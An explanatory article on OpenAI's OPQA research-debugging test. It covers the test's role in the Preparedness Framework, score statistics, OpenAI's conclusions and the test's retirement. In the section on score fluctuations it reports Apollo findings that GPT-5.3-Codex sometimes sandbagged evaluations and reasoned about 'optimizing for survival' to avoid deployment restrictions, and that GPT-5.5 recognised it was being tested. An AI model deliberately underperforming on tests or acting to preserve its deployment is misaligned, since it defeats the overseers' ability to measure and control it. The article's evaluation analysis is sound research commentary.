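# OpenAI-Proof Q&amp;A (OPQA), a test of AI models on OpenAI's own research bottlenecks

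## What does the test ask a model to do?

OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA) is an internal OpenAI test of whether an AI model can work out why a piece of AI research has gone wrong. Its 20 problems held up OpenAI's own projects, and each took a team at the company more than a day to solve. OpenAI published scores on the test from August 2025, when it released GPT-5, to April 2026, when it released GPT-5.5. It has since dropped the test because a review found that some of the problems could not be solved under test conditions.

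OpenAI published OPQA scores in its system cards, the reports on safety and capability tests that it releases with a model. Much of a system card covers the model's conduct, such as how often it invents facts or complies with harmful requests. OPQA appears in the part where OpenAI assesses whether the model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards.

### The policy behind the test

OpenAI makes that assessment under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that dates from December 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The version that applied to the OPQA results, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out in April 2025. It deals with risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three capability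 areas that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI Self-Improvement.

OpenAI used OPQA for the last of these, AI Self-Improvement, which covers a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable. OpenAI is mostly concerned about pace. If models did much of the work of building their successors, new capabilities and risks could arrive faster than people could identify and deal with them, and people could lose control of the systems.

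The category has two thresholds. A model reaches High when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs would count as Critical: an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a full generation of progress (OpenAI's example is from o1 to o3, two of its earlier models) in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace that lasts several months.

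At the High level for self-improvement, OpenAI must apply stricter security controls, and at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In biology and cybersecurity, High also requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. OpenAI treats High self-improvement largely as an early warning, by which point it should have made significant progress on the safety and security work that Critical would require.

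OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) use a shorter definition of High than the framework does: "equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer". This wording leaves out "highly", which probably matters little, but it also leaves out the researchers and the 2024 baseline, which matters more. The framework defines High by a model's effect on a whole laboratory, meaning how much more its staff can do with the model than they could before. The shorter wording describes how skilled the model is on its own, and a model could meet one definition without meeting the other. For example, a model that often fails at an engineer's harder tasks might still add as much output as a human assistant for each researcher, because it is cheap and everyone can use it at once. In OPQA, a model works alone on a fixed set of problems,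 so the test bears more directly on the shorter definition than on the framework's.

To judge whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests as proxies for the capability it cares about. It sets score levels in advance, called "indicative thresholds", that suggest a model may have reached the actual threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, then weighs the results along with other evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI regards any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or tools might draw out more.

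### Twenty problems from OpenAI's own history

The earliest known OPQA score, 2%, is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The card describes the test in one paragraph, which OpenAI reused unchanged in the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 cards.

OPQA is based on 20 "research and engineering bottlenecks" from inside OpenAI. Each one delayed a major project by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs or product launches.

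For each problem, the model works in a container, an isolated computing environment, with access to the relevant code and run artifacts. Run artifacts are the logs, metrics and other files left by a training run or experiment. OpenAI describes this material as historical, so the model is examining a problem that people have already solved. It must identify and explain the root cause, the underlying fault that produced the visible trouble. OpenAI does not mention asking the model to fix the fault.

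OpenAI grades the answers by pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves on a single attempt, often averaged over repeated attempts. Scoring single attempts seems sensible for this kind of work, because a researcher with several competing explanations of a fault still has to find out which is correct, and checking each one might take a new experiment.

"OpenAI-Proof" means that each problem took a team at OpenAI over a day to solve. The name appears to allude to GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions whose creators called them "Google-proof" because capable people from outside the field did badly on them even with free use of the web. OpenAI does not mention GPQA when it explains the name, so the link is an inference. The analogy is loose, because OpenAI's problems held up people inside the company that had built the systems, and those people did eventually solve them.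 The day is also calendar time, which could mean several engineers working intensively or one engineer waiting overnight for an experiment to finish. OpenAI does not give the hours of labour behind each problem.

OpenAI names three sorts of trouble that a model might have to explain:

- **Unexpected performance regressions.** Something that used to work well now works worse. The term could cover a model that scores lower after a change, or a training system that has become slower.
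- **Anomalous training metrics.** A number that engineers watch during training behaves oddly. The error might jump suddenly, for instance, or fall faster than anyone can account for.
- **Subtle implementation bugs.** The code runs without crashing but computes something slightly different from what its authors intended.

These kinds of problem overlap, since regressions and odd metrics often come from subtle bugs. OpenAI does not say how many of the 20 problems are of each kind.

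### An invented example

OpenAI has not published any of the problems, so the example that follows is invented, including its numbers.

A team is fine-tuning a language model (training it further on selected examples) to write better long technical answers. The latest run finishes without an error message, but the model's score on long answers has dropped from 71% to 64%, while its score on short answers has not changed.

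The code history shows two changes since the last good run. One engineer added a new set of training examples. Another was short of memory on the chips, so they changed the code to process each batch in smaller chunks and combine the results. Chunking makes almost no difference to the outcome if it is done properly.

A model could easily write a fluent but wrong paragraph that blames the new examples and cites real ones from the files. Poor data is a common cause of poor models, and the timing fits. The new files also contain a few bad long answers, as any large collection of text does.

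The log of a small trial run from a week earlier contains evidence against that answer. That run used the new examples without the chunking, and its score on long answers was normal. This makes the chunking code the likely cause, and the fault turns out to be in how it averages the loss, the measure of error that training depends on. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own loss. The old code added up the loss over the whole batch and divided by the number of tokens in it. The new code averages within each chunk and then averages the chunks.

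Suppose one chunk holds an answer of 100 tokens and the other an answer of 900. Every token should have a weight of 1/1,000. Under the new code, each token in the short answer has a weight of 1/200 (half of 1/100) and each token in the long answer has a weight of 1/1,800 (half of 1/900). A token in the long answer therefore counts for a ninth as much as one in the short answer, so the run puts far too little weight on long answers, which the team wanted to improve.

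Another tempting mistake is to correctly blame the chunking but get the mechanism wrong. A model might argue that the chunking changed the effective batch size, so the learning rate (how far the model adjusts at each step) is now too high. A team that took this advice would use another run adjusting the learning rate and would still have the bug. The cards don't show whether OpenAI's grading would accept such an answer.

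The team in this story could settle the question by undoing one change at a time and running the training again. A model taking OPQA may not have been able to do this. OpenAI mentions a GPU, the type of chip used for training, in its description of another test in the same card, but not in its description of OPQA. The model probably had to reason mainly from the records it was given.

### How OPQA differed from the tests beside it

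OPQA was one of six tests that OpenAI used to assess GPT-5 for AI Self-Improvement.

| Test | What the model must do | How OpenAI checks the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix issues that users have reported in software projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site | Unit tests that the model does not see |
| OpenAI PRs | Reproduce a code change by an OpenAI employee from a written description | Hidden unit tests |
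| MLE-Bench | Build and train models for competitions on Kaggle, a data-science site | Whether the entry would earn at least a bronze medal |
| SWE-Lancer | Write code for commercially valuable software jobs | End-to-end tests by professional engineers |
| PaperBench | Replicate published AI research papers from scratch | A rubric that splits each paper into small gradable tasks |
| OPQA | Explain the root cause of a past problem at OpenAI | Pass or fail, by unpublished criteria |

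In the other five tests, a model has to produce something that works. In OpenAI PRs, for instance, the prompt describes the required change, and the model can run its code to see whether it breaks. In OPQA, the model starts from the symptoms, has to decide which of many files and numbers matter, and gets no error message if its diagnosis is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is the most similar to OPQA, since fixing an issue usually requires finding a fault first. But the model there is given a description of the issue, and its answer is code that either passes or fails the tests.

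This made OPQA an unusual addition to the set, and apparently a late one. Three weeks before GPT-5, OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, along with the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, lists the autonomy tests for that release as PaperBench, SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI PRs and a set of interview questions for OpenAI research engineers, and does not include OPQA. The list is second-hand and may be incomplete, so it is only moderate evidence that OPQA first appeared with GPT-5.

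In its December 2025 results for GPT-5.2, OpenAI no longer reported SWE-bench Verified or SWE-Lancer alongside OPQA under AI Self-Improvement. By April 2026, MLE-Bench was the only one of the original five still reported with OPQA under its own name. By then OpenAI had added Monorepo-Bench, which also tests code changes in a large internal repository, and a second debugging test.

### What OpenAI has not published

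Anyone outside OpenAI who wants to interpret an OPQA score has to do so without several basic facts:

- **The problems.** OpenAI has released no full problem and no sample. Some secrecy is understandable, since the material comes from the company's own code and training runs, and publication could let later models learn the answers.
- **The grading rubric.** It is unclear how complete an explanation had to be, or whether a person or another model judged it.
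- **Limits on time and tokens.** For MLE-Bench, by contrast, OpenAI states that the agent normally has 24 hours.
- **The number of attempts behind each average.** For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gives this as four per task.
- **A score for people under the same conditions.** OpenAI's teams did solve all 20 problems, but they presumably had colleagues to ask and could run new experiments.

The missing human score is the most serious of these gaps. For TroubleshootingBench, a biology test in the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI had 12 experts with PhDs answer the questions and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as the indicative threshold. The cards give neither a human baseline nor a threshold for OPQA. When a model fails a problem, readers therefore cannot tell whether the problem was beyond the model or the container lacked something that anyone would have needed to solve it.

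## How did models score, and how precise are the scores?

The highest OPQA score OpenAI has reported is 8.33%, equivalent to solving fewer than two of the 20 problems. Scores rose between August and November 2025, then levelled off and apparently fell. Most differences between models are too small to interpret because the test has so few problems and the models solve so few of them.

### The reported scores

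OpenAI tested two groups of models. GPT-5 and its numbered successors are general models, and OpenAI often adds "Thinking" to the names of versions that reason at length before answering. The Codex models are versions optimised for agentic coding, meaning long programming tasks that a model does largely by itself.

The cards cover at least eight models, but OpenAI states scores in the text for only four of them. It plots the others in charts, and its comments on the ranking put an upper limit on each score. Some scores are missing from the model's own card and appear in a later one. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes "meaningful gains" over GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without a number, and the GPT-5.2 card, published a month later, gives the model's score as 8%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) puts GPT-5.2-Codex "on par" with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4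 Thinking gives GPT-5.2-Codex's score as 8.33%.

| Model | Release | OPQA score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | August 2025 | 2% | GPT-5 card |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Chart only; below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 8% | GPT-5.2 card |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | Chart only; below 8% | GPT-5.2 card |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 8.33% | GPT-5.4 Thinking card |
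| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 5.8% | GPT-5.5 card |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | Chart only; below 8.33%, probably below 5.8% | GPT-5.4 Thinking card and GPT-5.5 card |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Chart only; below 5.8% (1.7% unconfirmed) | GPT-5.5 card |

The 1.7% for GPT-5.5 comes from an aggregator of benchmark results, and OpenAI does not state it in the text of the card. The upper limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking relies on an inference. OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest "of the three" but doesn't name the other two models. One is presumably GPT-5.5, and the other is probably GPT-5.4 Thinking, because OpenAI compares the same three models elsewhere in the card.

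Scores from different cards may not be strictly comparable. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI takes its comparison values from the latest versions of older models and warns that these can differ slightly from the values at launch.

The scores did not rise with each release. GPT-5.2 Thinking came out after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but scored lower. GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2-Codex, and GPT-5.5 scored lower still. The newer general models did not lag in this way on OpenAI's other tests of research engineering. For example, GPT-5.2 Thinking beat GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at reproducing code changes by OpenAI employees, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better than the models it was compared with on Monorepo-Bench.

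### What a percentage means on 20 problems

The calculations from here on are the author's own, worked from OpenAI's rounded percentages.

Each problem is worth 5 percentage points, so a score of 2% equals 0.4 of a problem, 5.8% equals about 1.2, and 8% equals 1.6. Fractions are possible because the scores are averages over repeated attempts.

The number of attempts per problem is unpublished, but the scores narrow it down. Suppose each attempt either passes or fails and the model tries every problem equally often. One attempt per problem would make every score a multiple of 5%, and five attempts (100 in total) would make every score a whole-number percentage. The smallest number of attempts per problem that can produce 5.8% is six, since 7 successes in 120 attempts is 5.83%.

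Six attempts per problem would also fit the other scores. GPT-5.2-Codex's 8.33% would be 10 successes in 120, and the unconfirmed 1.7% for GPT-5.5 would be 2 successes. GPT-5's 2% could also be 2 successes, because 1.67% rounds to 2%. In that case, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 would have had the same score, although OpenAI released them eight months apart. Twelve attempts would fit too, so six is the minimum, and the actual number could be higher.

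If each model made six attempts per problem, GPT-5.2-Codex had three more successes than GPT-5.3-Codex out of 120 attempts each. A single problem could account for the whole gap, if GPT-5.2-Codex solved it in three of its six attempts and GPT-5.3-Codex in none.

### Why repeated attempts do not make up for few problems

An OPQA score is uncertain partly because a model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Averaging over repeated attempts reduces this noise.

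The scores are also uncertain because the test has only 20 problems, a small selection of the faults that could hold up OpenAI's research. A different 20 might have included more problems that a given model could solve, or none. Repeating the same 20 doesn't show how a model would do on other problems.

If the 20 were a random sample, the variance of the score (the square of its typical error) would be:

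B/n + W/(n × k)

Here n is the number of problems and k is the number of attempts at each. B measures how much the model's true success rate varies from problem to problem, and W is the average run-to-run variance on a single problem. Raising k shrinks only the second term, so B/20 would remain even with thousands of attempts at each problem.

The size of B depends on how the successes are spread across problems. Suppose a model gets its 7 successes in 120 attempts by solving one problem six times out of six and another problem once. A rerun on the same problems would almost always give a score between 5.0% and 7.5%, because only the second problem's result is likely to change. But the score is not much better evidence about OpenAI's research problems in general than one success in 20.

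One success in 20 is very weak evidence of a model's underlying success rate. The exact 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying rates compatible with the result, runs from about 0.1% to 25%. A model that failed all 20 problems could still have an underlying rate of up to about 17%.

If the 7 successes came from seven different problems, each solved once in six attempts, the standard error (the typical error from sampling) would be about 2 percentage points, compared with about 5 if nearly all of them came from one problem. OpenAI has not published results for individual problems, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

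OpenAI calculates confidence intervals for its pass@1 scores with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the model's recorded attempts at each problem and measures how much the score varies. It cautions that this method captures randomness between attempts but not all of the variation between problems, so the intervals can be too narrow for very small tests. The risk is greatest when the model has made few attempts and its success rate on a problem is near 0% or 100%.

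GPT-5.3-Codex's seven successes could have come from at most seven of OPQA's 20 problems, so it would have failed every attempt at 13 or more. The bootstrap assumes the model would always fail those problems, but a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail six attempts in a row more than half the time.

The confidence intervals above also assume that the problems are a random sample, but they are not. OpenAI chose problems that had delayed its own teams, and some proved unsolvable under test conditions. The intervals show how imprecise a score from 20 problems is, but they cannot be used to predict how often a model would succeed at debugging in ordinary research.

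### Which differences are large enough to trust?

The table below gives a rough estimate of how often two equally capable models would differ by at least the observed amount. It uses Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts. The calculation assumes six attempts per problem throughout and treats all 120 attempts as independent.

| Models compared | Successes out of 120 | Chance of a gap at least this large |
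|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5 | 10 and 2 | 3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5 | 7 and 2 | 17% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 and 7 | 62% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 (unconfirmed score) | 7 and 2 | 17% |

The drop in score from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference between 8% and 8.33%. Neither difference is enough to rank the three Codex models.

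The rise from GPT-5 to the best Codex models has more support, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex both scored about 8%, which makes a single lucky run less likely. These models probably solved one or two of the 20 problems more reliably than GPT-5 did. But this doesn't show that they were four times as good at diagnosing research problems. Attempts at the same problem are not independent, and eight extra successes could come from two problems. Both Codex models may also have solved the same problems.

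Other evidence from the time suggests a smaller improvement. OpenAI describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's gains across its self-improvement tests as "modest". METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes. Its estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 15 minutes, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily.

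Whether GPT-5.5 really declined is harder to judge. If the 1.7% is correct, the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex is as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That would be some evidence that GPT-5.5 was worse at these particular problems. But eight models make 28 pairs, so a few gaps this large could appear by luck, and this one depends on the 1.7% figure, which OpenAI has not stated in words.

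### Possible explanations for the ups and downs

Chance could explain most of the pattern. If some of the differences are real, how the models worked through long tasks may have contributed to them.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the later Codex models use compaction, which lets a model continue a task across several context windows. A context window is the text a model can take into account at once. OpenAI credits compaction for much of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's improvement on cybersecurity tests, where commands can produce long logs that fill the window. OpenAI allowed the model up to ten windows in those tests. OPQA also involves logs and large amounts of code, so compaction could plausibly have helped there, but OpenAI does not credit it for any OPQA result.

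Outside testers found little benefit from compaction on other kinds of task. METR did not find that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max performed significantly better with compaction than with METR's usual set-up, though METR may not have made full use of the feature in the time available. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, used compaction only on tasks that had produced very long runs. It saw a slight overall improvement on its tests, but the model did worse in some settings.

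Compaction also does not explain the later scores well. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.3-Codex uses it, yet that model scored no higher than GPT-5.2-Codex. By March 2026, Irregular, a security company, had also used compaction when testing a non-Codex model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI does not say whether it used compaction when testing that model on OPQA.

Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers, might have affected the scores. For PaperBench, the test of replicating research papers, OpenAI used "Extra High" effort in the cards for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex but "high" effort in the GPT-5.2 card. It does not give the setting for OPQA. If it used the same settings for OPQA, the Codex models could reason about the evidence more than GPT-5.2 Thinking could.

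A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, raises this possibility because GPT-5.3-Codex seemed clearly better than GPT-5.2-Codex overall but did not do well on the self-improvement tests. One reason to take this seriously is that Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, and that in some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

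There is no direct evidence of sandbagging on OPQA, however, and chance could explain three fewer successes in 120 attempts. GPT-5.5 also scored below GPT-5.3-Codex, even though OpenAI reports that Apollo found no sandbagging by GPT-5.5 in its sandbagging tests. Apollo's finding is not conclusive, because GPT-5.5 often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

The commentary recommends examining the problems that GPT-5.2-Codex solved and GPT-5.3-Codex missed, which would help to distinguish bad luck from a real loss of ability or a deliberate failure. OpenAI could do this from its own records, but none of the cards includes such a comparison.

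## What did OpenAI infer from the scores about automating AI research?

OpenAI concluded that every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was below the High threshold for AI Self-Improvement. From December 2025, it made the stronger claim that its test results ruled out High. OPQA was part of the evidence. The low scores suggest that the models were far from fully automating research, but they are weaker evidence that the models were below High. OpenAI has not shown how a mid-career engineer would do on the same problems, and a model could speed up research considerably without being able to solve them.

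### The conclusion in each card

| Model | Tests reported for AI Self-Improvement | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI PRs, MLE-Bench, SWE-Lancer, PaperBench, OPQA | "did not meet our High thresholds" |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | OpenAI PRs, MLE-Bench, PaperBench, OPQA | "can rule this out" |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI PRs, MLE-Bench, PaperBench, OPQA | "can rule this out" |
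| GPT-5.3-Codex | Monorepo-Bench, OPQA | "can rule out High" |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Monorepo-Bench, MLE-Bench, OPQA | "can rule this out" |
| GPT-5.5 | Monorepo-Bench, MLE-Bench, Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, OPQA | "can rule this out" |

For GPT-5, OpenAI reported "modest improvement" across all six tests. Four months later, it wrote that the GPT-5.2 models, like their predecessors, did not have "a plausible chance" of reaching High. OpenAI has used nearly the same sentence to rule out High in each later card, although the tests it bases this on have changed.

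OpenAI used the least evidence to assess GPT-5.3-Codex, relying on only two tests. The model performed close to its predecessors on Monorepo-Bench and slightly below GPT-5.2-Codex on OPQA. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI brought back MLE-Bench, and the model did significantly better on it than earlier models. OpenAI still ruled out a High rating but did not say how much improvement would have changed its conclusion.

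The cards give no threshold for OPQA, so readers can't tell how close a score of 8% was to changing OpenAI's conclusion, or whether a score of 30% would have changed it.

OpenAI is more explicit about cybersecurity, where it sets "canary thresholds", or warning levels, for its tests. It treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in cybersecurity because the model met all of these thresholds, even though OpenAI was not certain that it had the capability. OpenAI also says that excelling on all three cyber tests is necessary but not sufficient for High, so a poor result on any one of them rules out High. The cards contain no such rule for self-improvement.

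The launch version of the GPT-5.5 card apparently named the wrong model in its conclusion, saying that the results ruled out High for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The web version now names GPT-5.5, as does the passage quoted in *GPT 5.5*, a review of the card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz from the week after the launch. Apart from the model's name, the conclusion is identical to the one in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card. The reused text doesn't explain how OpenAI weighed the new results, though the error doesn't mean that OpenAI skipped the assessment.

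### The argument OpenAI needs

OpenAI does not explain how a low OPQA score supports its conclusion. The argument seems to need five premises:

1. A model must have the skill that OPQA measures in order to reach High.
2. A performant mid-career research engineer could solve a good share of the problems.
3. The test gave the models a fair chance to solve them.
4. OpenAI got the best performance out of the models that it could.
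5. The models nearly always failed.

If all five premises are true, the models lacked a skill that a mid-career engineer has, and so were below High. There is good evidence that the models failed, even though the scores are imprecise. The other premises are more doubtful.

### Would an engineer have done better?

OpenAI chose problems that had each held up a team for more than a day, which makes the test hard for anyone. Suppose an engineer runs into 100 bugs in a year, diagnoses 95 of them within a day, and needs more time or help with the other five. On a test of only those five, the engineer would score close to zero after a day's work. A much weaker engineer, who could diagnose only 60 of the 100, would probably get about the same score.

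An engineer with more time might do considerably better, since OpenAI's teams eventually solved all the problems. The model might have had an advantage if the container includes the results of experiments that the original team had to wait for. OpenAI does not say whether it does.

The obvious way to find out is to give the test to some engineers. OpenAI has collected expert scores for several of its biology tests, and they show that a raw percentage can mislead. The GPT-5.2 card reports a median expert score of only 22.1% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, and every model tested did better. Without that expert score, a reader who saw a model score 25% could easily conclude that it was far below an expert. If a typical mid-career engineer would get 5% on OPQA under the same conditions, several of OpenAI's models have already matched them.

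That figure of 5% is only an illustration, and the true one could be 50%. But OpenAI's conclusion depends on which it is.

### Did OpenAI see what the models could do?

OpenAI later found that some OPQA problems were impossible under test conditions, so no model could have scored 100%. That alone probably doesn't explain the low scores. GPT-5.2-Codex's score of 8.33% equals about 1.7 of the 20 problems. If half the problems were impossible, its success rate on the rest would still be only 17%. For that rate to reach 50%, about 17 problems would have to be impossible.

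It is hard to tell how much better the models might have done with more help. OpenAI says it tried several ways to draw out GPT-5.2's abilities, including different prompts and scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), but it still treats the results as a lower bound.

To say that a model is below High, OpenAI needs an estimate of the most the model could do, which a lower bound can't provide without a further assumption. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the scores were so low that no likely improvement would close the gap, but it can't measure that gap without a threshold.

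Some evidence supports OpenAI. When METR assessed GPT-5, OpenAI assured METR that there were no known elicitation techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance. This assurance comes from OpenAI itself and covers only GPT-5.

Results from cybersecurity tests suggest that scores can depend heavily on how much computation a model uses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt on short cybersecurity tasks and 100 million on simulated network attacks. According to OpenAI, the institute saw performance keep rising up to those limits. OpenAI has not published the token limit for OPQA, so nobody outside the company knows whether OPQA scores would have risen in the same way.

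A model also gets little credit on OPQA for a diagnosis that it finds only occasionally. Suppose a model has a one-in-six chance of solving a problem. Its expected score on that problem is 17%, but if OpenAI ran it 20 times, there would be a 97% chance that at least one answer was right. Someone would still have to find the right answer among the wrong ones, but that could be worthwhile when a major project is stuck, particularly if a short experiment can check each answer. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, by contrast, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials.

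A low score is also evidence of low ability only if the model was trying to do well.

### Can a model speed up research without solving these problems?

A model that fails nearly every OPQA problem could still help researchers with easier work, such as writing code, setting up experiments and fixing ordinary bugs, which takes up much of their time.

Suppose researchers spend 10 hours in every 100 on problems as hard as those in OPQA, and a model gives them no help with these but makes everything else twice as fast. Work that took 100 hours now takes 55 (10 plus 45), so the researchers are about 1.8 times as fast. That might be comparable to the gain from giving each of them a human assistant, which is roughly how the Preparedness Framework defines High.

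The same example shows why low OPQA scores are stronger evidence against Critical, which OpenAI equates with fully automated research, than against High. Even if the model did the other 90 hours of work instantly, people would still need 10 hours for the hard problems, so research could become at most ten times as fast. Research also couldn't be fully automated while the model needs people to solve those problems.

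When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, it said the team behind the model had used early versions to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. The model scored 5.8% on OPQA, which is compatible with that claim because a model can help with debugging without being able to solve the hardest cases alone. OpenAI made the claim in a product announcement and gave no measurement of the time saved, so the claim doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High either.

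In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI says that bugs waste computing power and delay the testing of research ideas. It expects debugging to be "an early bellwether" of research ability, because many debugging tasks involve searching through a lot of information but don't require new infrastructure. This seems plausible for debugging in general, but OPQA contains only problems that were unusually hard to diagnose, so models might start to do well on it rather late. GPT-5.5 scored a median of 50.5% on OpenAI's other debugging test, whose bugs took experienced researchers hours to days.

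To measure progress towards High directly, OpenAI would need to compare how much its researchers get done with and without a model, but the cards report no such comparison.

### METR's assessment of GPT-5

The GPT-5 card also includes an outside assessment by METR, which spent three weeks testing whether the model posed risks from autonomy. OpenAI gave METR background information and access to some of the model's reasoning. According to the card, METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast. METR expected this to remain true for further improvements up to about the size of the one from o3 to GPT-5.

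METR relied partly on its estimate that GPT-5 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 15 minutes. METR calls this task length the model's 50% time horizon. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 5 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, and the estimate for o3 was 1 hour 30 minutes. METR also identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed and was confident that these failures showed real limits on its ability. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR revised the estimate for GPT-5 to 3 hours 34 minutes, which is within the original interval.

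METR measures tasks by how long they take people to complete, so its results provide the comparison with people that OPQA lacks. They also make GPT-5's 2% on OPQA unsurprising. A model that fails half of the tasks that take people two to four hours should fail most problems that take a team more than a day, although METR uses different kinds of tasks and OPQA counts calendar time rather than working time.

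METR's conclusion doesn't show whether GPT-5 was below High. A model could be as useful as giving every researcher an assistant and still fall far short of a tenfold speed-up. Even one of the signs of Critical, a generation of progress in a fifth of the usual time, is only a fivefold speed-up.

METR also noted that AI research can speed up as soon as a company starts using a model internally, before any public release, so if it had found a serious risk, the best time to add safeguards would have passed before it received access. It recommended assessing models before or during training, with a margin for further progress. OpenAI includes no METR assessment in the self-improvement sections of its cards for GPT-5.2 through GPT-5.5.

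### An outside reading of the GPT-5.5 results

Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's High threshold "ludicrously high" but agrees that GPT-5.5 did not meet it. He thinks the model would probably miss a fairer threshold too. His criticism of the threshold is a real objection to the policy, since OpenAI means High to be an early warning. A model that could do everything a mid-career research engineer does might be close to automating research altogether, which would leave little time to prepare for Critical.

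He bases his view on all four self-improvement tests. GPT-5.5 improved little on Monorepo-Bench and the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, while the MLE-Bench score rose from 23% to 37%. On OPQA, he reports a fall from 5.8% to 1.7%. The benchmark aggregator also gives 1.7%, so that figure is more likely to be a correct reading of OpenAI's chart. He calls the fall a regression, but a gap of that size could easily be chance.

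He concludes that the results are "enough to rule out a step change". This claim is more modest than OpenAI's and better supported by OPQA, because he compares GPT-5.5 with earlier models, not with an engineer. If a model had solved ten of the 20 problems, OpenAI would have had strong evidence of a new ability, whatever an engineer might have scored. However, a model could make smaller but important gains on ordinary research work without any change in its OPQA score.

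Mowshowitz has less confidence in OpenAI's testing as a whole. He thinks it would have caught a very large jump in capability but might well miss a dangerous ability in a narrow area. He judged that GPT-5.5 was unlikely to pose major new risks, but he based this mostly on his overall impression of the model, including how people were reacting to it.

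## Why did OpenAI drop the test, and what do its replacements show?

OpenAI dropped OPQA in June 2026 because a review found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under test conditions. The closest replacement is another debugging test, and its results suggest a very different level of ability. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 78% on it. OpenAI still places Astra below High, but it has not said what score would suggest that a model had reached that level.

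### The withdrawal

OpenAI announced the change in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), two months after it published GPT-5.5's OPQA result. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. According to OpenAI, OPQA contained "some problems that were not solvable under test conditions", which made the overall results harder to interpret. OpenAI retired Monorepo-Bench at the same time because models were starting to score too high for the test to separate them. It also wanted tests closer to the realistic, end-to-end tasks that newer models can attempt.

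OpenAI repeated this explanation in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. None of the three cards gives the number of faulty problems or explains what was wrong with them. They also don't date the review, so it is unclear whether OpenAI knew about the fault when it used OPQA to assess GPT-5.5. The cards don't include corrected scores for the older models, and OpenAI's tests for Astra don't include a repaired OPQA.

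A problem could be impossible if the container lacked the evidence needed to solve it. In the invented example from earlier, the log of a small trial run pointed to the chunking code rather than the new training examples. Without that log in the container, both explanations would fit the evidence and a model could only guess. A problem could also be impossible if the original team found the cause by running a large new experiment, and the container had neither the results nor the chips to repeat it.

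An expert would be just as stuck as a model on such a problem. OpenAI would probably have noticed this if it had asked a few engineers to attempt OPQA under the same conditions.

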